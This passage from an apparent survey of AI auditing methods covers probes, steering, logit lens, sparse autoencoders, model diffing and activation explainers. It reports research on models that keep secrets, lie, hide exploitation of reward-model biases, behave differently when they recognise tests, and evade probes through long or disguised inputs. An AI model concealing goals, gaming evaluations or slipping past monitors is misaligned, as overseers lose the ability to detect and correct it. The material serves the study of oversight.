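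Even that small gain came only partly from a linear probe. EleutherAI's black-box method had a 9-billion-parameter judge answer the question itself, list the claims in the reply and decide whether any were deceptive. The white-box version added the probability that the suspect model would call its reply honest when shown its own conversation. It used a linear probe only when the transcript included tool use and the judge found no claims it could check. All five linear probes the team later tested on a wider set of lies ranked honest replies above lies in at least one dataset.

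The contest may make black-box judges look better than they would in a real audit, because many of the lies contradicted public facts, which a judge can check from its own knowledge. EleutherAI demonstrated this effect with 120 trivia questions. The suspect always replied that it did not know the answer, but separate tests had shown that it could answer half of the questions. Three judges distinguished that half from the rest with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, although the replies were identical, apparently because the judges tended to be able to answer the same questions as the suspect. A judge is less likely to share a suspect's knowledge of its own secret goal.

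More complex detectors have had similar trouble with new kinds of lie. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied. The models reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the kinds of lie they had trained on, but only 0.70 to 0.75 on others. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, scored 0.98 to 0.99 on its own lies without this training, when the researchers just asked whether it had lied.

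### Probes in everyday use

Developers already use probes on live traffic, though the best-documented case concerns harmful requests, not lies. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports that Google DeepMind runs probes on Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes reuse activations the model computes anyway, and the paper's best ones cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model that reads every request.

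Averaging a probe's scores over tokens proved to be a serious weakness. A simple linear probe missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long inputs, many of which were close to a million tokens. If an attack takes up 200 tokens of a 900,000-token input and each of them scores 10 points above the rest, the average rises by only about 0.002. An auditor who used such a probe on a long record of an AI agent's work would have the same problem.

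Judging an input by its highest-scoring passage instead of its average score reduced missed attacks to under 2%, but flagged almost 14% of harmless long inputs. For further tests, the researchers chose a probe that gives more weight to informative tokens and takes the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless inputs, but it missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to disguise their purpose. Accuracy improved further when the probe handled the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8%, to a language model.

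### False alarms when lies are rare

Kramár and colleagues set their threshold by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as serious as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. The same reasoning applies to detecting lies.

Suppose a probe catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest replies, and that one reply in 10,000 is a lie. In a million replies, the probe would catch 90 of the 100 lies and wrongly flag 9,999 honest replies. Fewer than one in 100 of the roughly 10,000 flagged replies would be a lie. At two minutes each, checking them all would take one person about 336 hours, or more than eight working weeks.

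For half the alarms to be real, the probe could wrongly flag only about one honest reply in 11,000. A few thousand ordinary conversations would be enough to set a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, but this lower rate requires far more, because a sample of a few thousand may not contain any reply that scores high enough.

Having a language model check the flagged replies can remove most of the false alarms. If it keeps 90% of the lies and 1% of the other replies, 81 lies and about 100 false alarms remain. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, which may not be true if, for example, both tend to flag fiction.

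Auditors can often avoid the problem by asking questions the model is likely to lie about, though these are hard to identify. Cooney and colleagues asked their gender-hiding models 78 questions about the user's gender and 80 about other matters, such as the user's age. If such a model lied in all 78 replies about gender and answered the other questions honestly, the same probe would flag about 70 lies and one honest reply.

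### How steering works

Steering uses a direction to change the model's behaviour instead of measuring it. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises the common recipes. The simplest runs one pair of contrasting prompts through the model and subtracts one activation from the other. Contrastive activation addition, introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), averages the differences over hundreds of pairs, so that accidental features of individual prompts largely cancel out. For $n$ pairs of prompts $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$, with $a(x)$ the activation at the last token of a prompt at the chosen layer, the vector is

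$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a(x_i^+) - a(x_i^-)\right)$$

While the model writes its reply, the auditor adds a multiple of $v$ to the activation $h$ at that layer for each new token:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, m\, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Dividing by $\lVert v \rVert$, the length of $v$, gives a vector of length 1, and $m$ is the typical length of an activation at that layer. A strength $\alpha$ of 0.2 therefore adds a vector a fifth as long as a typical activation, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes in the opposite direction. The later layers continue from the changed activation. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) use this scaling in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*.

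### Steering models that recognise tests

Auditors have so far used steering mainly to deal with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results overstate how safe it is in ordinary use. *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of Anthropic's June 2026 system card (the developer's published report on a model's tests), calls the rate of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 significant. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned because the model so often said it was being tested.

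Asking the model whether it thinks it is being tested does not solve the problem, because the question itself suggests a test (*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, 2025). Auditors would prefer to turn off the model's recognition that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes.

Hua and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on a model they had trained to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, when it recognised a test but not in ordinary use. They built a steering vector from the model as it was before this training, using 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in a pair might say that the model was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. With the vector added, the model wrote code as it would in ordinary use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. Success was easy to check by counting type hints, but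 these are harmless, and a model that hides a dangerous goal during tests may be harder to steer.

Heidari and colleagues applied the same 16 pairs to six open models. In each, the resulting direction separated test questions from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But the probe score was about as poor as a random direction at predicting when a model would mention being tested. At least 93.9% of each model's replies showed no sign of such awareness. The researchers then steered four of the models. Steering three of these towards the test side made them mention tests more often, as expected. Steering the other way changed little, because the models already seldom mentioned tests.

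Anthropic has used steering in its own pre-release tests. The Claude Opus 4.6 system card, as quoted in *Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering*, reports that suppressing evaluation awareness led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly going along with harmful instructions and misuse. *Balancing rigor and utility* gives the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 a misalignment rate of 0% without steering and 8% with it. If the increase came from removing the model's awareness of the test, the test without steering had missed real misbehaviour.

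*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), by researchers outside the developers, applied the method of Hua and colleagues to a test of whether models favour their own survival. Suppressing evaluation awareness in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B barely changed the self-preservation score. Steering towards awareness lowered it from 56.7% to 39.9%, which shows that the vector affected the model. The small change under suppression therefore suggests that awareness had probably not distorted the original result much. The researchers could not steer Claude Haiku 4.5, a closed model, or DeepSeek-R1, a very large open one.

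### Side effects of steering

A change in behaviour under steering does not by itself show that the model had recognised the test, because the vector may contain something other than the intended idea. *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* suggests that vectors meant to contrast human and automated grading may share a direction for the presence of any grader. The pairs in Hua and colleagues' method also contrast a human with an AI, so that difference could account for part of the steering effect.

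Steering can also weaken a model's safety training. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes how vectors for other behaviours, such as power-seeking, can make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. If a steered model misbehaves more often, the vector may have revealed its normal behaviour or damaged its ability to refuse. The damage is obvious at high strengths, where Heidari and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B sometimes returned empty replies. An auditor can look for less obvious damage by adding random vectors of the same length and by testing the model on unrelated tasks. If random vectors increase misbehaviour just as much, evaluation awareness is not the explanation.

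Even a good steering vector may not remove all the effects of evaluation awareness. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* separates the direction for recognising a test from the direction for acting on it, and finds that a model can shift towards its test behaviour with little increase in how often it mentions the test. So if a model mentions testing less often after steering, an auditor can't assume that it has stopped adapting to the test.

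A model may also detect that it is being steered. *Steering Awareness* (2025) trained models to detect vectors added to their activations. The best model detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts not used in that training, with no false alarms. The trained models did not resist the steering, and in one test they were easier to steer than before. The result shows that models can be trained to detect steering, but not that commercial models already do so.

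## Logit lens, sparse autoencoders and before-and-after comparison

An auditor must already have a property in mind, such as lying, to train a probe or build a steering vector. If the auditor suspects a hidden flaw but does not know what it is, three other methods can suggest candidates. The logit lens converts an activation into a list of likely words. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into features that people can try to label. Before-and-after comparison subtracts an earlier version's activations from the current model's, which leaves whatever the later training changed.

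### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the model's final step, the one that produces word scores, to an earlier layer. For the activation $h_i^l$ of token $i$ after layer $l$, it calculates

$$p_i^l = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_i^l)\right)$$

where $W_U$ is the output matrix and norm is the rescaling that the model applies just before it. This gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the auditor reads the top of the list. The hope is that a word the model is holding back will show up in the middle layers, before later ones suppress it.

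The logit lens comes from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, who tried it on GPT-2. After the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", one guess from an earlier layer was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive". According to the post, the method works because each layer adds a small change to a running list of numbers, so the coordinates stay roughly the same across most layers.

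In another example from the post, GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma" in a passage that used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, but the lens ranked the word low in every layer until the last few. The model must have carried the information through the earlier layers in a form that the lens could not read, so a word's absence from the list does not show that the model lacks the concept.

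The logit lens also fails on models whose layers use different coordinates. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for two open models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for these differences in coordinates. The researchers used gradients to calculate how a small change to an activation at one layer affects the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 texts to get a matrix $J_l$ for each layer, then applied the output step to $J_l h_i^l$ instead of $h_i^l$.

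The Jacobian lens brought up "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to pander to biases in the system that graded its training, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model prone to writing malicious code. Both models' flaws were already known, which makes such words easier to recognise as clues. The basic method finds only concepts that fit in a single token, and readings from about the first third of the layers were mostly uninterpretable.

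The ordinary logit lens needs the output matrix and activations from one layer. Building a Jacobian lens also requires gradients. A developer could instead run the ordinary logit lens and send the auditor only the word lists.

### Sparse autoencoders

A model can represent far more concepts than an activation has numbers, so a single number rarely stands for a single concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate the concepts. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and describes each activation as a sum of a few of them. An encoder computes how strongly each feature is active in an activation $x$, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

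$$f(x)=\text{ReLU}(W_e x+b_e) \qquad\qquad \hat{x}=W_d f(x)+b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts both matrices and the constants $b_e$ and $b_d$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j(x)$$

The squared distance measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activation. The sum penalizes the total strength of the active features, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty.

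The two-number activation (3, 1) shows the effect of the penalty. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 and every direction has length 1. Two features along the axes can rebuild the activation exactly with strengths of 3 and 1, for a loss of 0.4. A single feature pointing at (3, 1) needs a strength of only about 3.16, for a loss of about 0.32. If activations like this one are common, training tends to produce a single feature for them.

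*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) used dictionaries of 16,384 features for Llama 3 8B and 131,072 for Gemma 2 9B. Some SAEs replace the sparsity penalty with a fixed limit on how many features can be active. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI trained an SAE of this kind on GPT-4o, with 2.1 million features, 64 of them active for each token.

Training a sparse autoencoder produces numbered features without names. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways to interpret a feature. A researcher can read the texts that activate it most strongly, look for vocabulary tokens with similar embeddings, or have a language model write a description. Neuronpedia publishes automatic descriptions for several open models. These descriptions are guesses from examples, so an auditor should check any that matter against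 the texts that activate the feature.

An auditor must also pick out the informative features, because many of the active ones reflect grammar or other routine patterns. Cywiński and colleagues multiplied a feature's average strength by $\log(1/d)$, where $d$ is the share of all tokens on which the feature is active. A feature active on one token in 10,000 gets a weight of 9.2, and one active on half of all tokens gets 0.7.

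An auditor can use a finished SAE with only the activations from the layer it was trained on, which is layer 50 for Goodfire's Llama 3.3 70B release. A public SAE may lack features that a safety auditor would want. Before release, Goodfire removed about 30% of the features from its SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5% from its SAE for Llama 3.3 70B. The removed features included some that never became active and others that the company considered harmful, most of which related to graphic descriptions of crime.

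### Reusing an SAE on a fine-tuned model

Public SAEs are trained on a few standard models, but an auditor often studies a version that someone has trained further. To test whether SAEs carry over, researchers replace a model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting the next token. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B did almost as little damage to the chat version's predictions as SAEs trained on the chat version. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports the same for a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right, except at its deepest layer.

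For the smaller Gemma 2 2B, *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that prediction error rises by 0.863 for the base model and 0.886 for the chat model. An increase of 0.863 means that the probability of the correct token typically falls by a factor of about 2.4. An SAE can therefore carry over to the chat model with little additional error and still lose a lot of information.

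Results for particular concepts can also be worse than the average suggests. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measured how closely the base model's SAE could reconstruct the direction associated with refusing a request in Gemma's chat model. The similarity was 0.86, where 1 means an identical direction, and it rose to 0.98 after the SAE was trained further on chat data.

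Lieberum and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly a model uses its existing features, and adds some new ones that have little effect on predicting the next token. A rare hidden behaviour could depend on one of these new features. An SAE trained before the fine-tuning would lack that feature, and the omission would barely change the average prediction error.

An auditor who has the old model and the fine-tuning data can update the SAE. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes training the SAE further, first on the old model with the new data, then on the new model with the old data, and finally on the new model with the new data. Changing the model and the data separately helps show which features the fine-tuning changed.

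If nobody has published an SAE for any version of the model, the auditor can train one, but this takes hundreds of GPU-hours for a single layer of a 70-billion-parameter model. The auditor can instead use the logit lens, which needs no such training, or feed the model's replies to a different model that has an SAE. The latter can reveal patterns in the replies, but not anything in the audited model that doesn't show up in them.

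### Models that keep a secret

Cywiński and colleagues tested the logit lens and SAEs on three families of models that use a piece of information while denying that they have it:

- The secret-word models, made from Gemma 2 9B, give hints about a word ("gold", "moon" or "flag") but never say it.
- The hidden-instruction model, made from Llama 3.3 70B, obeys an instruction that the prompt contains in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits, but will not reveal what the instruction is.
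- The user-gender models, also made from Gemma 2 9B, give advice that assumes the user is a woman, or in another version a man, but claim not to know.

Small language models acted as auditors, simulating an overseer less capable than the model under test. Gemma 3 4B looked for the word and the gender. Llama 3.1 8B, chosen because it cannot decode Base64 itself, looked for the instruction. The researchers told the auditor what type of secret to expect and showed it a single exchange, either alone or with clues from the tested model's activations. The auditor had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction.

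In the table, "ordinary" prompts are everyday requests, such as asking for a hint, and "direct" prompts are demands for the secret. The figures for the word and the gender are percentages of correct guesses, so random guessing would score 50 on the gender. The figures for the instruction are GPT-4's ratings, from 0 to 100, of how close the best guess came.

| Evidence | Word, ordinary | Instruction, ordinary | Gender, ordinary | Word, direct | Instruction, direct | Gender, direct |
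|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange alone | 42 | 24 | 52 | 1 | 13 | 50 |
| With logit lens tokens | 84 | 19 | 68 | 4 | 21 | 66 |
| With tokens whose embeddings resemble the activation | 85 | 49 | 56 | 3 | 52 | 58 |
| With tokens for SAE features | 85 | 35 | 58 | 3 | 42 | 61 |
| With descriptions of SAE features | 62 | 20 | 85 | 1 | 26 | 87 |
| With a prefilled reply | – | – | – | 4 | 96 | 95 |
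| With a prefilled user turn | – | – | – | 7 | 97 | 98 |

On ordinary prompts, at least one kind of clue helped with each secret, but the best kind varied. Descriptions of SAE features were the most useful clues to the user's gender but didn't help uncover the hidden instruction. An auditor who doesn't know what the secret is would have trouble deciding which clues to trust.

As a control, the researchers extracted the same kinds of clues from the original models, before fine-tuning. Logit lens tokens from these models lowered success at guessing the secret word from 42% to 19%, and guesses about gender stayed near chance or fell below it. Only the hidden instruction became slightly easier to guess, because the original Llama can already decode some Base64. The useful clues therefore came from what the models had learned in fine-tuning. The control also shows that a list of irrelevant words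 can badly mislead an auditor.

Prefilling, which needs no access to internals, did much better on direct prompts. The researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. They also had the model complete a user's message in which the user guesses the secret. Both methods scored above 90 for the instruction and the gender. Neither worked well for the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Asking for it in another language improved the results.

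How well prefilling works depends on the wording of the opening. Ten openings for the gender models had success rates between 45% and 88% on the prompts that the researchers used for tuning. The researchers could choose the best one because they knew the answers, which a real auditor would not. Commercial services also don't normally let customers have the model complete a user's message.

Activations gave less useful clues here because a model can refuse without representing its secret. It has to represent gold in some way to write a hint about it, but not to reply that it can't reveal the word. The researchers conclude that the secret was present in the activations for only a fraction of such replies. This mainly affected the secret word. The gender clues came from pronouns such as "my" in the user's question and were as informative on direct prompts as on ordinary ones. An auditor who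 reads activations should therefore give the model tasks that require the suspected knowledge instead of asking about it.

White-box methods looked better in an earlier draft of the paper. The researchers had trained the secret-word and gender models on only a few hundred examples, almost all related to the secret. This biased the models' activations towards the secret and made the secret word unrealistically easy to read from the secret-word models. For the revised version, they added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. The secrets still came from a single round of fine-tuning, and the authors expect that secrets which arise more naturally may be harder to find.

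### Subtracting the earlier model

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied the same bias by comparing models before and after fine-tuning. They ran both versions on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between their activations in the middle layer, separately for each of the first five tokens. For token position $j$ and texts $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the average difference is

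$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_k)-h_j^{\text{earlier}}(x_k)\right)$$

The researchers read this difference with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts the difference into a prompt asking the model to repeat a token, then records what the model writes. They also used the difference as a steering vector. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to express such differences in sentences.

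One model had acquired a preference for cats after training only on number sequences. Patchscope returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model with the activation difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about coffee for cat lovers.

The tests covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. An automated auditor based on GPT-5 received the readings and the steered replies and could send five prompts to both versions of each model. It identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, and for 82% with the readings but no prompts. The best auditor that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

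These results are much more favourable to white-box methods than those of Cywiński and colleagues, but they depend on narrow training data. If every training text is about cake, a model can reduce its error by constantly shifting its activations towards cake. When the researchers cancelled this shift, the models did worse on the fine-tuning texts, and two of the three they tested did better on ordinary text. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened the traces substantially. With equal amounts of the two, no auditor averaged more than 2 on a five-point scale, where 2 means naming the general topic. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no traces.

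However, adding unrelated data does not always hide a flaw. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, adding unrelated data made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two and about equally hard in four.

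The training method strongly affected how hard a quirk was to find. Quirks included in a model's original post-training were often among the hardest, and this is closer to how a flaw would arise in a commercial model. Comparing two versions of a model generally worked better than reading one alone, while SAEs gave little valid signal. The models had only about a billion parameters, so results may differ for larger ones, but these results suggest that success on models with a flaw added afterwards is a poor guide to success on commercial models.

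Even a clear difference between two models does not show what caused it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found signs of topic-specific censorship by comparing base and chat models. Llama 2 showed no similar change on topics sensitive in China. According to the paper, such a comparison cannot distinguish a behaviour that the developer installed on purpose from any other effect of post-training.

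### When the earlier checkpoint is missing

A before-and-after comparison requires an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before the training in question. If a company has fine-tuned an open model, the original is usually available to download. For a closed model, only the developer has the earlier checkpoints, so the auditor depends on the developer to provide the right one. The comparison will largely miss any flaw already in the earlier version, because subtracting one version from the other cancels most of what they share.

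The comparison can also use a checkpoint from well before the fine-tuning. When Minder and colleagues compared ten models that had learned false facts with base versions from before any chat training, their auditor did about as well. However, Szablewski and colleagues point out that many leading models have no natural reference version.

The access required also depends on what the auditor compares. Minder and colleagues' logit lens readings need only activations from both versions and the output matrix. For Patchscope and steering, the auditor must also insert the difference into a model while it runs. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a technique that subtracts one version's weights from the other's and looks for the directions that changed most, so it needs both full sets of weights. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares word scores, which an auditor could get with grey-box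 access to both versions. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends comparison to models with different designs by training one dictionary of features for both. An auditor could then use another developer's model as the reference, but many of the differences would be unrelated to any flaw.

An auditor without internal access can still compare two models' replies. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested two ways to do this on 1,000 prompts from real users. In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between the two replies to each prompt, and software groups similar differences and summarises them. The other method feeds the replies to Llama 3.3 70B and uses Goodfire's SAE to find features that are active more often on one model's replies than on the other's.

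The two methods were about equally good at predicting differences on 500 new prompts, and the simpler one described the differences in more general terms. Both revealed that a version of Qwen trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. Both also showed that a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed Google model, used more tables than the stable version. A count confirmed this, with tables in 13.9% of the preview's replies and 0.7% of the stable version's. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found an advantage for SAEs only when comparing many models at once.

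Kempf and colleagues did not test comparisons of the models' own activations, so their results do not contradict those of Minder and colleagues. Their one clear failure suggests where internal access might help. When they compared one of the user-gender models with the original Gemma, neither method revealed the model's assumption that the user was a woman. Both turned up side effects of the fine-tuning instead, such as shorter and less detailed replies. The researchers later found that the model had never stated the assumption in its replies to these prompts, and they think access to its internals could plausibly have revealed it. In the tests by Cywiński and colleagues, an auditor using SAE descriptions identified the right gender 85% of the time, but already knew that the secret concerned gender.

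## Models trained to describe activations in words

With an activation explainer, an auditor doesn't have to supply labelled examples, as a probe requires, or interpret lists of words or features, as the logit lens and SAEs require. Activation oracles answer the auditor's questions about an activation, while natural language autoencoders describe it without needing a question. Both write fluent English, which makes them easy to use but can make their mistakes hard to notice.

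### Activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues start with a copy of the model they want to study and train a low-rank adapter that lets the copy read activations. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the model represents a film review as positive. The auditor runs the review through the original model and saves the activations for three of its tokens at layer 18. The oracle's prompt consists of the layer number, three question marks as placeholders, and the question "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, software adds one saved activation at each placeholder:

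$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

Here $h_i$ is the oracle's own activation at placeholder $i$ and $v_i$ is the saved one. The formula rescales $v_i$ to the length of $h_i$, so the same oracle can read activations from different layers, or the difference between two activations. The remaining layers process the result like any other text, and the oracle writes an answer.

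An ordinary language model does this badly, so the researchers trained the oracle on about a million examples with known answers. In 600,000 of them, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the place the activations came from. Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions, such as what the sentiment or verb tense was or whether a statement was true. The other 64,000 asked about the instructions a model was following, such as the required tone. None of the training activations came from a model with a planted secret.

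The researchers tried the oracles on four auditing tasks, three of which used the secret-keeping models built by Cywiński and colleagues. The oracle received a single question and the activations from a prompt that demanded the secret. It named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On the hidden instruction it scored 59%, compared with 52%, and it also beat the earlier white-box methods at identifying the user's gender. It matched or exceeded the best black-box method on the word and the gender, but on the hidden instruction it fell far short of the prefilled user turn, which had scored 97 in the earlier tests.

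The fourth task used six models that had learned to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Half of their training data was ordinary chat. The oracle read the difference between each model's activations and those of the model before this training, and an auditing agent used the oracle's answers to guess what the training had been about. The agent averaged about 2 on a five-point scale, where 2 means that it named the topic but did not notice that the advice was bad. Agents using the earlier method of reading activation differences also averaged about 2, and agents that could only chat with the models scored slightly lower.

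The researchers also fine-tuned models on invented facts about 100 fictional people. They gave the oracles activations from a sentence containing only a person's name, then asked about details such as the person's favourite food or sport. Oracles for three open models answered correctly about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained copies, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The sentence did not contain these facts, so the oracles must have got some of the information from the activations. Most of the answers were still wrong, and because the training did not teach the oracles to express uncertainty, they often answered with little basis.

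### Natural language autoencoders

An auditor's question can also suggest its own answer. If the auditor asks an oracle whether a model has inferred that the user speaks Russian, the oracle may guess yes. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026, avoid this problem because they receive only the activation and a fixed prompt.

An NLA has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description of it. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original activation $h$ and the rebuilt one:

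$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2\right], \qquad z \sim AV(h)$$

where $z$ is a description from the verbalizer $AV$, and $AR$ is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer's output is a series of separate words, through which gradients cannot pass, so it learns by reinforcement learning instead. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

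The researchers score an NLA by the fraction of variance explained, which compares its error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The formula does not require the descriptions to be readable. In early experiments, some NLAs began to produce garbled text while their reconstructions kept improving. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the texts that produced the activations. They also penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from the style of those summaries.

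A description can suggest an explanation that an auditor might not have thought of. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions mentioned that language well before the model switched to it, often before anything in the prompt plausibly pointed to it. The researchers therefore suspected a fault in the training data, and they found examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language.

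### Finding the motive of a misaligned model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. The model had trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score replies during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover that the model's odd habits exploited biases the model had learned about.

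Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when it had an NLA but no access to the model's training data. Without an NLA, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. If the auditor can repeat the search, ten independent attempts at a 13% success rate would have about a 75% chance of at least one success, compared with at most 26% at a 3% rate. The auditor would still have to work out which of the ten reports, if any, were right.

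The NLA helped the agent connect the habits to their cause but did not significantly increase the number of habits the agent found. When the agent could search the original training texts, which included the fictional study, the search worked well by itself and the NLA added nothing. The NLA had also started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained traces of the study. An outside auditor would need the model's weights or the developer's help to repeat this.

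### Test awareness that goes unmentioned

Evaluation awareness is hard to measure when a model does not mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for it in Claude Opus 4.6 by choosing 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript and generating a description of the activations at each one. Another model then checked the descriptions for references to a test. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one description contained such a reference.

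In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness of being tested by this measure. In seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its replies. Anthropic reports rates of 16% on a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. The rate in ordinary conversations on claude.ai was below 1%.

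The measure is sensitive to errors because one description out of 50 is enough to count a transcript as aware. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware by mistake. The low figure for ordinary conversations suggests that errors are rarer than that, but they may be more common on test prompts, because those often look like exam questions.

The researchers therefore checked whether the measure changed when it should. Steering the model towards evaluation awareness raised the figure in all six evaluations tested, and steering away from it lowered the figure. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic lowered the figure or left it the same. The measure evidently tracks some difference between tests and ordinary use. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that this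 difference need not be a belief that a test is under way. An activation that merely encoded artificial wording or a benchmark's format would respond to these changes in the same way.

The measure can also miss awareness. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the model stated its awareness in more transcripts than the measure flagged, because the 50 sampled tokens rarely fell near the relevant passage. An auditor can use the figures to compare evaluations, but not to estimate how often the model recognised a test.

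### Plausible text that the activation does not support

Explainers sometimes confabulate, producing plausible details with no basis in the activation. One NLA description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. An auditor can catch such an error by reading the text, but cannot check a claim about the model's unstated reasoning this way.

Training on reconstruction does not rule out these errors. Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. Similarly, someone told to look for "the man drinking a martini" at a party can find the right guest even if his glass contains water.

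Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether a released NLA's reconstructor could identify which of two descriptions better fitted an activation. It chose correctly in all 320 comparisons when the alternative described a different conversation, but only 60.2% of the time when the alternative was a fluent version of the same description with one claim made false. The second result comes from 35 cases and has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so it is not clearly better than the 50% expected by chance. A human auditor would have less information than the reconstructor, which compared each description with the actual activation.

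The two parts of an NLA might also develop a private code, so that a description means something different to the reconstructor than to a human reader. Neither study found much sign of this. Denamganaï had another model reword the descriptions, which barely affected the reconstructions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got similar results when they paraphrased descriptions or translated them into French.

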